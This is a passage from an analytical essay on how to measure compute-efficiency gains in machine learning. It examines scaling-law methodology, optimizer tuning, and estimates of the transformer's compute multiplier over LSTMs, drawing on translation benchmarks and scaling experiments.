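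A search over training settings can change the verdict substantially, as the case of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) shows. This older optimizer uses one learning rate for all parameters, whereas Adam adapts the step for each. Researchers had reported that transformers could hardly be trained with SGD at all. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, varying the learning rate, the momentum (how strongly past updates carry over into the next one) and the batch size (the amount of text processed between updates). SGD could match Adam with batches of 64 sequences but was far behind with batches of 1,024.

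On a fixed amount of text, making batches sixteen times larger leaves one sixteenth as many updates. Adam makes up for this by achieving more with each update, but SGD does not. SGD even beat Adam when training a billion-parameter model for 850,000 updates with batches of only 16 sequences. The earlier verdict held for large batches but not for transformers in general, which tuning only the learning rate would not have revealed.

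A full search is usually impractical for the largest models, so researchers have to predict good settings from smaller ones. How they do this can determine whether a gain appears to shrink with scale. Wen and colleagues found that the speed-up from Muon, an optimizer that treats each matrix of parameters as a whole, fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Their fitted curves predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead found a speed-up near 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They adjusted Muon's learning rate for network width using a rule they had derived, and made weight decay inversely proportional to width. Without these adjustments, the speed-up quickly disappeared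 as the models grew.

Qiu and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen settings explain most of the conflict. This is plausible, because at 1.2 billion parameters Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW, so Muon may have been further from its best. But the two studies also differed in other ways, including how much text they used per parameter, and neither settles what happens at 7 billion. Poor settings for the new method at the largest sizes are enough to make a constant gain look as if it is shrinking, while poor settings for the old method would make it appear to grow.

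### The ladder of sizes and the frontier

To measure whether the multiplier grows, researchers train a series of models of increasing size, called a ladder, and train each size on several amounts of text. They then fit the scaling law to the compute-optimal frontier, which is the lowest loss at each level of compute. Porian and colleagues used 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and 12 levels of compute, each twice the one before.

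The runs also have to be complete. Most training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, and Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times during this phase, so comparing unfinished runs can rank them wrongly. The ranking also changed with the amount of training text. Muon was the best optimizer at up to four times Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, but two others overtook it at eight times. A result on the frontier may therefore not apply to a model trained for much longer.

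The bottom of the ladder needs as much care as the top, since an error that affects only small models tilts the whole curve. This happened to Kaplan and colleagues. Before a correction for batch size lowered their exponent for model size to 0.73, it was 0.88, even further from the 0.50 or so of Hoffmann and colleagues. Porian and colleagues reproduced the original method and then corrected it in stages. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

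| Method | Exponent for model size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 |
| Also counting the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| Also lowering the learning rate over the course of each run | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Constant learning rate again, but with settings tuned for each size | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 |

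The output layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out understated the compute of the largest models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. The warm-up, the initial phase in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. That was at least as long as the best training run for some small models. These models needed extra text to get past the warm-up, so the estimated best model size was too low at small compute budgets and rose too steeply as budgets grew. The original batches of about half a million tokens were also too large for small budgets, which allowed only a few hundred updates.

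Pearce and Song reached a similar diagnosis almost entirely by calculation. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the network works with. For models like those of Hoffmann and colleagues, Pearce and Song estimated that

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. If N is 10 million, the embeddings add another 10 million and double the total. If N is a billion, they add less than 5%. Pearce and Song took the fitted formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as the truth, simulated models in Kaplan's size range and left out the embeddings. The simulated data gave an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which set of constants they used, although the underlying values were 0.46 and 0.51. They recommend counting all parameters and all compute. In a comparison of architectures this is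 especially important if one of them has a larger share of its parameters in the embeddings.

A plausible loss curve does not rule out such errors. In the experiments of Porian and colleagues, the original method and the fully tuned runs produced almost the same curve of loss against compute. The original method gave the small models a higher loss than they should have had, but it also undercounted their compute, and the two errors nearly cancelled.

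### Uncertainty and a larger test run

A small error in an exponent can greatly change the multiplier. With the earlier hypothetical exponents of 0.080 and 0.093, the multiplier grows about 6.9-fold for every million-fold rise in compute. If the old architecture's exponent is uncertain by 0.005 in either direction, that growth could be from 3.3-fold to 14.5-fold. If a paper gives exponents without a margin of error, readers can't tell whether the gain is modest or very large.

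Porian and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly adding realistic noise to the measured losses and refitting the curve. These intervals cover only random variation. The first interval in the table runs from 0.82 to 0.85, and the power law fits the data almost perfectly, yet the result is far from 0.50 because the method was flawed. To catch such errors, researchers can repeat the fit without the smallest models, with another value for the irreducible loss, or with different training settings. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, recalculated their totals with the gap between the exponents 25% larger and 25% smaller.

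The last step is to predict the loss of a run larger than any in the fit, then train it. Porian and colleagues did this for a 901-million-parameter model at about three times their largest fitted budget. It reached a loss of 2.943, in line with the prediction. The curves from their less carefully tuned experiments extrapolated poorly, so a failed prediction can indicate bad tuning. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test at eight times their largest fitted budget.

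Testing a claim about the multiplier requires a larger run of each architecture, because the multiplier depends on both curves and the ranking of architectures can change with scale. Even accurate predictions for both runs don't prove that the comparison was fair. If the old architecture had equally poor settings at every size, its curve would be too high but could still extrapolate well.

### Training compute, time, memory and cost of use

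An advantage of counting training operations is that the result doesn't depend on whose computers the researchers used. But developers pay for time on hardware, and an architecture that needs fewer operations can still take longer to train. Suppose the old architecture needs 10^20 operations to reach some loss and uses 10% of the hardware's capacity, while the new one needs 1.2 × 10^20 operations and uses 40%. The old one is 1.2 times as efficient by operations, but the new one reaches that loss 3.3 times as fast on the same hardware.

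SGD, for example, can match Adam on about the same number of operations when it uses small batches, but small batches leave much of a large cluster idle, so Adam is the better choice for a developer in a hurry. SGD needs less memory for optimizer state, which may matter more to someone with a single processor.

Hardware can also affect a ranking because researchers choose settings to suit it. In studies from about the same time, Wen and colleagues found that the optimizer Muon beat the optimizer Mars, and Semenov and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues think batch size explains most of the difference. They used 128 chips and batches of at least 400,000 tokens, whereas Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, which suit a handful of processors.

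An architecture that needs less compute can need more memory. Chen and colleagues studied transformers that pass each token through some of their layers twice. If the second pass has its own parameters, the model needs about 6 to 8% less compute to reach a given loss than if both passes share them, but in their example it has to store 11 blocks of layers instead of 8. The version with shared parameters would be the better choice if memory were the main constraint.

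Finally, a model that takes less compute to train may take more to use. According to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, a transformer with 4 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has about the same loss as one with 2 billion parameters trained on 500 billion. The larger model takes 4.8 × 10^21 operations to train and the smaller one 6.0 × 10^21. In use, each model performs about two operations per parameter for every token, so the smaller one saves 4 billion operations per token and makes up for its extra training compute after 300 billion tokens.

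No single measure of resource use is right for every purpose. Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about how much performance a training budget yields, so training compute is a sensible first measure, though it leaves out hardware that sits idle while LSTMs train.

### Estimates from published models

Controlled experiments are expensive, and researchers outside the large companies can run them only at small scale. The alternative is to collect published results and fit a statistical formula that relates a model's loss to its size, the amount of training text and the year of publication. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) uses this method. It can include models that cost millions of dollars to train, and it captures improvements that nobody has isolated in an experiment.

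Its weakness is that published models differ in many ways at once, and budgets have grown while methods have improved, so their effects are hard to separate. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points to a further problem among models from the same year. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms, but some have better ones and may take this into account when deciding how much compute or text to use.

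Suppose two laboratories train models in the same year, and loss is inversely proportional to the amount of text raised to the power 0.37. The first laboratory uses ten times as much text as the second, and its better algorithms make each token worth two of the second's, so it has the equivalent of twenty times as much text. An analyst who sees only the tenfold difference will attribute the whole reduction in loss to the extra text and estimate an exponent of 0.48. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly improvement in loss divided by this exponent, so it will be too low. If the first laboratory's algorithms instead make each token worth only half of one of the second's, the estimated exponent will be 0.26 and the estimated rate of progress will be too high.

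The method therefore understates progress when better algorithms accompany bigger budgets within a year, and overstates it when they accompany smaller ones. Whitfill considers both patterns plausible. The companies with the most data may also have the best engineers, but a company with better algorithms may need less data to stay ahead. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate was 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and amount of text led to an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 led to one of 93%. These figures depend on how much the simulated laboratories differed, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

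Some evidence suggests that the estimates are too high. Ho et al. obtained an exponent for data of about 0.04, while experiments with fixed algorithms give about 0.37. If selection explained the whole gap, the estimated rate of progress would be about nine times too high. Dividing the exponential growth rate by nine would turn an estimated tripling of efficiency every year into a gain of about 13% a year. Whitfill calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho et al. attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

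Other choices by the analyst also matter. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) notes that the method assumes a particular form of scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right. A simpler approach is to track how much compute developers need to reach a fixed level of performance, but according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the estimated pace of progress can vary about tenfold depending on the level chosen. There may also be too few published models to test for growth with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) could not attempt this test because its starting models did not cover a wide enough range of training compute.

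Regressions are useful for a rough estimate of the field's overall progress, but they poorly measure what one architecture contributed. Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers randomly assign the algorithm or the compute. A controlled comparison comes close to this, because the researcher decides which architecture gets which budget. But Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can rule out better settings for the losing architecture.

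### A checklist for claimed gains

1. At what amount of training compute does the claimed multiplier apply, and did the researchers measure it there or extrapolate?
2. Did they tune the old architecture as thoroughly as the new one, including at the largest size? If not, a twofold gain may be only a difference in tuning.
3. Did both architectures use the same text, tokenizer and context length?
4. Does the compute count include every layer, and does the trend survive without the smallest models?
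5. How uncertain are the exponents, and how much does the multiplier change within that range?
6. Did larger runs of both architectures match the predictions?
7. Would the ranking be the same by training time, memory or cost of use?
8. If the estimate comes from published models, what else differed between them?

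## From LSTM to transformer: the size of the gain

Estimates of the transformer's compute multiplier over the LSTM run from 1, meaning no gain, to several hundred. The studies differ in compute, task and the kind of LSTM used as the baseline. Those from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest, but most of the numbers in the exchange between Christiano, Yudkowsky and Gwern came from them.

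### Translation in 2017

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer as a translation system and tested it from English into German and French. They used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the wording of a machine translation matches that of human translators. The main recurrent rival was Google's GNMT, which has eight LSTM layers that process the source sentence and eight that produce the translation, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019). Another rival, ConvS2S, replaced recurrence with convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), which introduced it, reported a lead of 0.5 BLEU points over GNMT for translation into German.

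Vaswani and colleagues listed these scores and amounts of training compute:

| System | German, BLEU | German, operations | French, BLEU | French, operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, one model | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 39.92 | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10^20 | 41.16 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| ConvS2S, one model | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10^18 | 40.46 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
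| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. Each ensemble in the table took eight times the compute of a single model. Ensembling raised GNMT's score by 1.7 points in German and 1.2 in French.

Much of the confusion about the transformer's gain comes from this factor of eight. In German, the small transformer used a seventh of the compute of one GNMT model and 1/55 of the compute of the GNMT ensemble. In French, where the small transformer scored below GNMT, the big one used a sixth of the compute of one model and about 1/48 of that of the ensemble. Christiano reads the gain as about 100 times for German and 10 times for French, and at least the German figure can only come from a comparison with ensembles. The big transformer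 used the same compute in German as a single GNMT model, although it scored 3.8 points higher.

The commenter who rechecked Christiano's numbers got speed-ups ranging from none to more than 300 times, depending on the method. The simplest method, dividing BLEU by compute, is not very sensible. It makes the small transformer look about six times better than the big one, because each additional BLEU point takes more compute than the last.

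A second method tries to allow for this by comparing the compute needed for each extra point. In German, going from the small to the big transformer added 1.1 points for about 2.0 × 10^19 extra operations, or 1.8 × 10^19 per point. Going from one GNMT model to eight added 1.7 points at about 9.2 × 10^19 per point. By this measure, the transformer is about five times as efficient. The same calculation for French gives a ratio of about 145. The commenter used this method with several baselines and reported ratios of about 5 for German and 100 to 300 for French.

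Transformers look so much more efficient in French because the small transformer did badly there, which makes the step up to the big one seem to need very little compute for its gain, and not because of anything about the language. *Simplifying Neural Machine Translation with Addition-Subtraction Twin-Gated Recurrent Networks* (2018) reports a recurrent system that beat the small transformer in French by 0.49 points after training on only a third of the available sentence pairs. Combining four models raised the score by just 0.47 points, which supports the commenter's view that ensembling is an inefficient way to use compute. As the commenter acknowledged, the second method also compares unlike things, since it enlarges the transformer but only duplicates the competing models.

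The operation counts in the table are also estimates. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of processors and by an assumed speed for each processor. For the big transformer, 3.5 days on eight processors at 9.5 × 10^12 operations per second each gives the table's 2.3 × 10^19. This method counts the whole processor even when an LSTM leaves half of it idle, so the ratios include the transformer's better use of hardware.

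The most defensible estimate from this table is that a single GNMT model used at least six or seven times as much processor time as the transformer. This is a minimum because the transformer also scored higher, and GNMT would have needed more compute to match it. The saving exceeds Christiano's factor of four, but the table covers only one scale per language, so it can't show whether the saving grows with scale.

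### Two early comparisons across scales

For the graph that Gwern cited, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs with one, two and four layers on the same web text and with the same context length as their transformers. They plotted loss against the number of parameters, excluding embeddings. The transformers had a lower loss, and the gap widened as the models grew. The LSTMs did about as well as the transformers on tokens early in the context, so the gap came from later tokens.

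The graph does not show how much more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer. Suppose an LSTM needs five times as many parameters to reach the same loss. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the LSTM also used about five times as many operations, because both architectures need roughly six operations per parameter per token. But an LSTM with fewer parameters might have reached that loss with less compute by training on more text. Kaplan and colleagues did not fit a compute-optimal curve to the LSTMs, so although the graph is good evidence that the transformer's lead grows with model size, it is poor evidence of how large that lead is.

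Gwern's other source, *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), did have compute curves, but for audio. In it, Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol of Amazon trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next stretch of a speech recording. Gwern concluded from their fits that the transformers were already twice as efficient in the range tested, and that the transformers' reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.197, compared with 0.167 for the LSTMs.

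Gwern then asked what this difference would amount to at the scale of GPT-3. The speech models had used about 0.1 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^18 operations, and GPT-3 had used 3,640, which is 36,400 times as much. If a transformer's compute rises by that factor, its reducible loss falls to 36,400^(−0.197), or about 12.6% of its starting value. An LSTM whose loss is to fall by the same proportion needs its compute to rise by a further factor x, where

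(36,400 × x)^(−0.167) = 36,400^(−0.197)

x = 36,400^(0.197/0.167 − 1) = 36,400^0.18

The answer is about 6.6. Gwern got 6.38 because he rounded the fall in loss to three digits before solving for x, and the large exponent, 1/0.167, magnified the rounding error.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Both architectures start level. If the twofold lead in the tested range is a lead in compute, the multiplier at GPT-3's scale would be about 13.
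- Exponents from speech apply to text.
- Both power laws hold over a 36,400-fold increase in compute that nobody tested.
- The irreducible loss is right. The best speech models had a loss of about 0.32, and the fitted irreducible loss was about 0.30. If the true value were 0.31, half of what looks like reducible loss at that point would not be reducible, and both exponents would change.

The estimate is uncertain in both directions because the speech task is so close to its irreducible loss. Gwern considered 6.38 a lower bound, on the grounds that the task was too easy to bring out the difference, but that does not follow from the numbers. Being close to the irreducible loss shrinks the gap in loss between two architectures, but not necessarily the compute multiplier. The exponents are also so close that if each were off by 0.005 in opposite directions, x could be anywhere from about 3.4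 to 13.

### Estimates from published models and from the literature

Ho et al. fitted their statistical formula to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and included a term for whether a model was a transformer. The term corresponds to a compute multiplier of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

The interval is wide because developers who adopted transformers also changed optimizers, tokenizers and training text. The estimate is also a single number for models of very different sizes. If the true multiplier grows with compute, 7.2 is some kind of average over those models, and a different set of models would give a different average even for the same architectures.

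Gundlach and colleagues later cited the same study for a gain of 60 from the switch to the transformer. They don't explain how they got that number, which lies outside the interval of Ho et al. The better figure to quote from the study is 7.2, along with the interval.

Gundlach and colleagues also cite *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), in which Jack Sanderson and colleagues estimated a gain of 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 operations. The big transformer of 2017 used close to that much compute, and comparing it with single GNMT models gave a gain of about six times in French. The estimate of 20 to 50 times is compatible with the upper part of Ho et al.'s interval.

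### The scaling experiment of Gundlach and colleagues

Gundlach and colleagues presented the most direct measurement at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same text and fitted a compute curve to each architecture.

Both ladders had eight steps, with widths from 32 to 256 (width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 11.2 million. All models used the GPT-2 tokenizer and trained on samples of C4, a public collection of web pages. The transformers trained on passages of 128 tokens. The models trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, twice Chinchilla's ratio, so that no run would stop before it reached the frontier.

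The LSTM was a standard single-layer model without attention. Most of its settings came from a 2017 study of LSTM language models by Melis and colleagues, who found that one layer worked best for a model with 10 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues checked this at their largest and smallest sizes, where one layer clearly beat two. Unlike the earlier study, they did not use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing a small dataset. Their models saw each piece of web text only once, and removing dropout lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

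They put equal effort into tuning each architecture's learning rate at four or more sizes, and used a fitted trend to set it at other sizes. They then fitted a power law to each architecture's compute-optimal frontier, assuming an irreducible loss of 1.9.

They ran a modern transformer, with the refinements developers have adopted since 2017, and a "retro" one that undid four of them to approximate the original design. Their lines were almost parallel, with the modern version ahead by a factor of about 1.3, while the LSTM's line was flatter than both. So the growth in the multiplier comes from the switch from the LSTM to something like the 2017 transformer, and the later refinements add a roughly constant shift.

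To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, which uses about 10^15 operations. At a lower loss, the multiplier is 29. It is about 77 at the frontier compute budget of 2017 and 352 at that of 2023, though the 352 figure is for a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule rather than Chinchilla's.

The first version of the study, from November 2025, had somewhat different numbers:

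| Where measured | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Lower loss (4.4 in the first version) | 26 | 29 |
| Frontier budget of 2017 | 91 | 77 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Kaplan's rule | 725 | 352 |

The multipliers at small scale rose slightly, but the largest one fell by half. Working back from the multipliers to the exponents shows why. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, Kaplan's rule uses about 3.7 times as much compute as necessary, so a well-proportioned retro transformer would have a multiplier of about 352 × 3.7, or 1,300. At 10^15 operations, its multiplier is 7.9/1.33, or about 5.9. The multiplier grows about 220-fold while compute grows 13-million-fold, so the multiplier is proportional to C^0.33, where C is the transformer's compute. With a transformer exponent of 0.093, the LSTM's exponent must be about 0.070.

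Applying the same steps to the first version gives C^0.39 and a difference of about 0.026 between the exponents, compared with 0.023 in the revision. That decrease of 0.003 halved the gain at the high-compute end, even though the multiplier at the low-compute end went up.

### How far the result extrapolates

The budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations is about 65,000 times what the largest transformer in the experiment used, which was about 2 × 10^17 by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The extrapolation is much longer for the LSTM, which would need 352 times the transformer's compute to reach the same loss, or about 4.6 × 10^24 operations. By the same rule, that is more than a hundred million times what the largest LSTM in the experiment used, and no one has trained an LSTM with anywhere near that much compute.

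The multiplier also depends on which model's compute we hold fixed. On the same curves, an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10^22 operations would have the same loss as a well-proportioned transformer trained with about 6 × 10^19, a multiplier of about 220. When the transformer has the 1.3 × 10^22 operations instead, the multiplier is 1,300.

The compute budget is not very large by current standards, at about one twenty-fourth of what GPT-3 used in 2020. Gundlach and colleagues took it from the trend for notable AI models in general. If the curves can be trusted, the multiplier is even larger for the biggest models.

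Sensitivity tests by Gundlach and colleagues showed that these totals depend mainly on the difference between the exponents. If the multiplier at 10^15 operations stays as measured, reducing the difference between the implied exponents by 25% lowers the 352 to about 70, and increasing it by 25% raises the 352 to about 2,500.

An error of 25% is plausible. Even at a loss of 5.3, which is within the range of the experiment, the modern transformer's estimated lead is 7.9 using the fitted curves and 5.9 using the individual training runs, a difference of about a third. The first version fitted only points above 10^16 operations, which left a short range of LSTM runs for estimating a slope.

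The transformer exponent is also more trustworthy than the LSTM exponent, because it can be checked against Porian and colleagues, who found values from 0.092 to 0.106 with the same tokenizer and similar text. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs to check the LSTM exponent against. They point out that researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers well, and similar work on LSTMs would probably make the difference smaller.

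The short passages, by contrast, could well understate the multiplier at the context lengths developers actually use. With only 128 tokens of context, a transformer has little distant text to draw on, and Kaplan and colleagues found that the LSTM's weakness was in predicting later tokens, which have more text before them.

Multiplying separately measured gains can also inflate the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues removed the later refinements from the modern transformer one at a time and measured how much efficiency was lost. Multiplying these gains by the gain from the LSTM to the retro transformer gave 21.7 times, but the measured gain from the LSTM to the modern transformer was 7.9 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in the original because the other parts don't fit it. An estimate that combines the gains from innovations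 in different papers is likely to be too high for the same reason.

The experiment is strong evidence for a multiplier of about six to eight at 10^15 operations, and reasonable evidence that the multiplier grows beyond that scale. The figure of 77 requires extrapolating the transformer's curve by only about a factor of ten, but the LSTM's by much more. I would not rely on even the order of magnitude of the 352 figure.

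### The LSTM with attention as the baseline

A more basic objection is that Gundlach and colleagues may have compared the transformer with the wrong LSTM. Theirs had no attention, but the best translation systems before the transformer already did, as Vaswani and colleagues noted in their abstract. GNMT, for example, could attend to every position of the source sentence while generating a translation. Christiano had raised the same point with Gwern. On this view, a plain LSTM has two handicaps, its lack of attention and its recurrence, and the transformer paper removed only the recurrence.

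In translation, the objection holds up well. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018) describes RNMT+, an LSTM system with attention. Its developers at Google added several techniques that had proved useful in the transformer, such as running several attention steps in parallel. In French, RNMT+ and the big transformer both beat GNMT by about 2 points, with RNMT+ slightly ahead. The two had similar numbers of parameters, and RNMT+ needed fewer operations to process a sentence.

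Combining eight GNMT models had gained only 1.2 points in French. Better design and tuning of the same basic kind of network therefore raised the score more than an ensemble with eight times the compute, and it removed the transformer's lead. Similarly, optimizers that challenged AdamW lost most of their advantage once somebody tuned the AdamW baseline.

This comparison doesn't fully measure the compute multiplier. It counts operations per sentence, but total training compute also depends on how many sentences each model was trained on. The systems used different numbers of processors, 32 for RNMT+ and 16 for the transformers, and the small transformer was the fastest to train. Sentences are also short, so a recurrent network has little to store in memory, particularly when attention gives it direct access to the source words. And RNMT+ came a year after the transformer and borrowed from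 it, so it could not have been the baseline in 2017. The comparison helps show the disadvantages of recurrence, but not how much the field gained that year.

The objection is weaker for language modelling. A language model has no source sentence to attend to, and the standard LSTMs of 2017, including those of Melis and colleagues, had no attention over their own earlier text. Gundlach and colleagues therefore used roughly the baseline that language-model developers had at the time. Their multiplier measures the whole gain from that baseline to the transformer, but does not show how much of it an LSTM with attention could have achieved.

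None of the studies here tested whether attention is the source of the transformer's better exponent. A test would require training LSTM language models of increasing size that attend to earlier tokens, and fitting a compute curve to them. If attention were the source, these LSTMs would scale about as well as transformers when compute is measured in operations, and the transformer's own contribution would mainly be faster training on parallel hardware. That would support Christiano's account of many contributions from different places, but the gain over the plain LSTM would be just as large.

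### The measurements side by side

The table gives the transformer's compute where it is known. The exponents are for reducible loss against compute.

| Source | Task and baseline | Compute | Multiplier | Exponent difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaswani and colleagues | German translation, one GNMT model | 3.3 × 10^18 | At least 7 | Not measured |
| Vaswani and colleagues | German translation, GNMT ensemble | 3.3 × 10^18 | At least 55 | Not measured |
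| Vaswani and colleagues | French translation, one GNMT model | 2.3 × 10^19 | At least 6 | Not measured |
| Vaswani and colleagues | French translation, GNMT ensemble | 2.3 × 10^19 | At least 48 | Not measured |
| *The Best of Both Worlds* | French translation, RNMT+ | Operations per sentence only | About 1 | Not measured |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Text, LSTMs of one to four layers | Compared by parameters | None given | Gap widens with parameters |
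| Droppo and Elibol | Speech, LSTM | Up to about 9 × 10^18 | About 2, in Gwern's reading | 0.030 |
| Gwern, from Droppo and Elibol | Speech exponents applied to GPT-3's scale | 3 × 10^23 | 6.6, or 13 with the initial lead | 0.030, assumed |
| Ho et al. | Published language models | Mixed | 7.2 (3.3 to 45.7) | Not estimated |
| Sanderson and colleagues | LSTM to transformer | About 10^19 | 20 to 50 | Not given |
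| Gundlach and colleagues | Text, one-layer LSTM without attention | 10^15 | 7.9 | About 0.023, implied |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, extrapolated | About 2 × 10^18 | 77 | The same |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, extrapolated, Kaplan's rule | 1.3 × 10^22 | 352 | The same |

Several rows are at or near 10^18 to 10^19 operations, so scale can't explain why their multipliers differ. Much of the difference comes from the choice of baseline. The multiplier is about 1 against a well-tuned LSTM with attention, at least 6 or 7 against the single GNMT models that existed in 2017, and perhaps 77 against a plain LSTM. Christiano's remark that the effect "isn't that big" is defensible for the well-tuned LSTM, borderline for the GNMT models, and wrong for the plain LSTM.

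Only two of the studies fitted compute exponents to both architectures. Both found a better exponent for the transformer, which suggests that the multiplier grows with compute. For every million-fold increase in the transformer's compute, the multiplier grows about 12-fold using the exponents from the speech study and about 90-fold using those implied by the text experiment. Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found that architecture hardly affects the exponent for training data, so any such growth probably comes from how well each network uses additional parameters.

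## Why LSTMs fell behind, and what later recurrent networks show

The third test asks whether LSTMs stalled, which would mean that their loss stopped falling as their compute rose.

No study discussed here found that LSTMs stall at larger scales. Hestness and colleagues fitted power laws to LSTM language models in 2017, and Gundlach and colleagues later did so as a function of compute. But the largest LSTM in the work by Gundlach and colleagues had 11 million parameters, about a ninth of the size at which Gwern said LSTMs floundered. They also assumed that LSTMs and transformers approach the same irreducible loss, so their fit could not have predicted a stall. Whether a large enough plain LSTM would stop improving is still unknown.

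Researchers did find something that levelled off, which was how much LSTMs gained from having more text to read.

### A memory of fixed size

Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss at each position in a 1,024-token passage and found that the LSTMs' deficit came from later tokens. The transformers' loss kept falling as the preceding text grew longer, while the LSTMs' loss levelled off at a higher value.

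The transformers' loss fell roughly as a power of the token's position, and it fell faster in larger models, so they gained more from additional text. This alone could make the gap between the architectures widen with size. Suppose that a transformer's loss at position t is proportional to t^(−0.10), and that an LSTM matches it for 100 tokens and then stays level. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the LSTM's average loss is 15% higher. If the exponent is −0.15 for larger models and the LSTM still levels off after 100 tokens, its average loss is 22% higher. In this example, LSTMs improve with size but fall further behind transformers.

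Kaplan and colleagues also saw that a model learns short-range patterns first and long-range ones only later in training. Much of the transformer's advantage therefore doesn't appear in small or brief training runs.

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested the LSTM's use of context more directly by shuffling, replacing or deleting earlier words and measuring how much worse a trained LSTM's predictions became. On two standard datasets, the model used about 200 tokens of context on average. Changing the word order beyond the most recent 50 tokens made no difference, which suggests that the model retained only the rough topic from more distant words. It might retain the fact that a passage concerns a trial, but not who accused whom.

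Making an LSTM bigger is an inefficient way to give it more memory, because doubling a layer's memory quadruples its parameters. A layer that stores 1,000 numbers has about 8 million parameters, and one that stores 2,000 has about 32 million. A transformer layer of width 1,000 stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory grows with the text and reaches two million numbers after 1,000 tokens.

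Other recurrent designs can add memory with fewer extra parameters than an LSTM needs. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, built a network from units that each have several memory cells, and trained it to predict Wikipedia text one character at a time. When they quadrupled the parameters, the best design went from 512 units with 15 cells each to 1,024 units with 25 each. This increased total memory 3.3-fold, whereas the same increase in parameters would have doubled an LSTM's memory. Their best networks followed a steady scaling trend across a thousandfold range of parameters. Their main experiments limited parameters rather than compute, so the result can't be converted into a compute multiplier over transformers.

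### Steps that have to wait for each other

The LSTM's other handicap is that it has to finish one token before it can start the next. An operation count misses this because it leaves out the time a processor spends fetching numbers from memory. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard approximation called the roofline model. If a processor can fetch numbers and do arithmetic at the same time, the slower of the two determines how long the work takes. An Nvidia H100 can do 989 trillion operations and move 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so it has to do about 295 operations for every byte it moves, or its arithmetic units will sit idle.

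In an LSTM layer of width 4,000, the part that processes the layer's own previous output has 64 million parameters, which take up 128 million bytes. If the processor trains on 32 passages of 1,000 tokens at once, each step of the pass that makes the predictions needs 4 microseconds for arithmetic but 38 to fetch the parameters. Each step must end before the next can begin, so the thousand steps take about 38 milliseconds.

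A layer with the same number of parameters but no dependence between tokens can process all 32,000 tokens together. It fetches its parameters once and finishes in about 4 milliseconds. Both layers do 4.1 trillion operations, so they look equal when compared by operation count, although the recurrent layer takes nine times as long.

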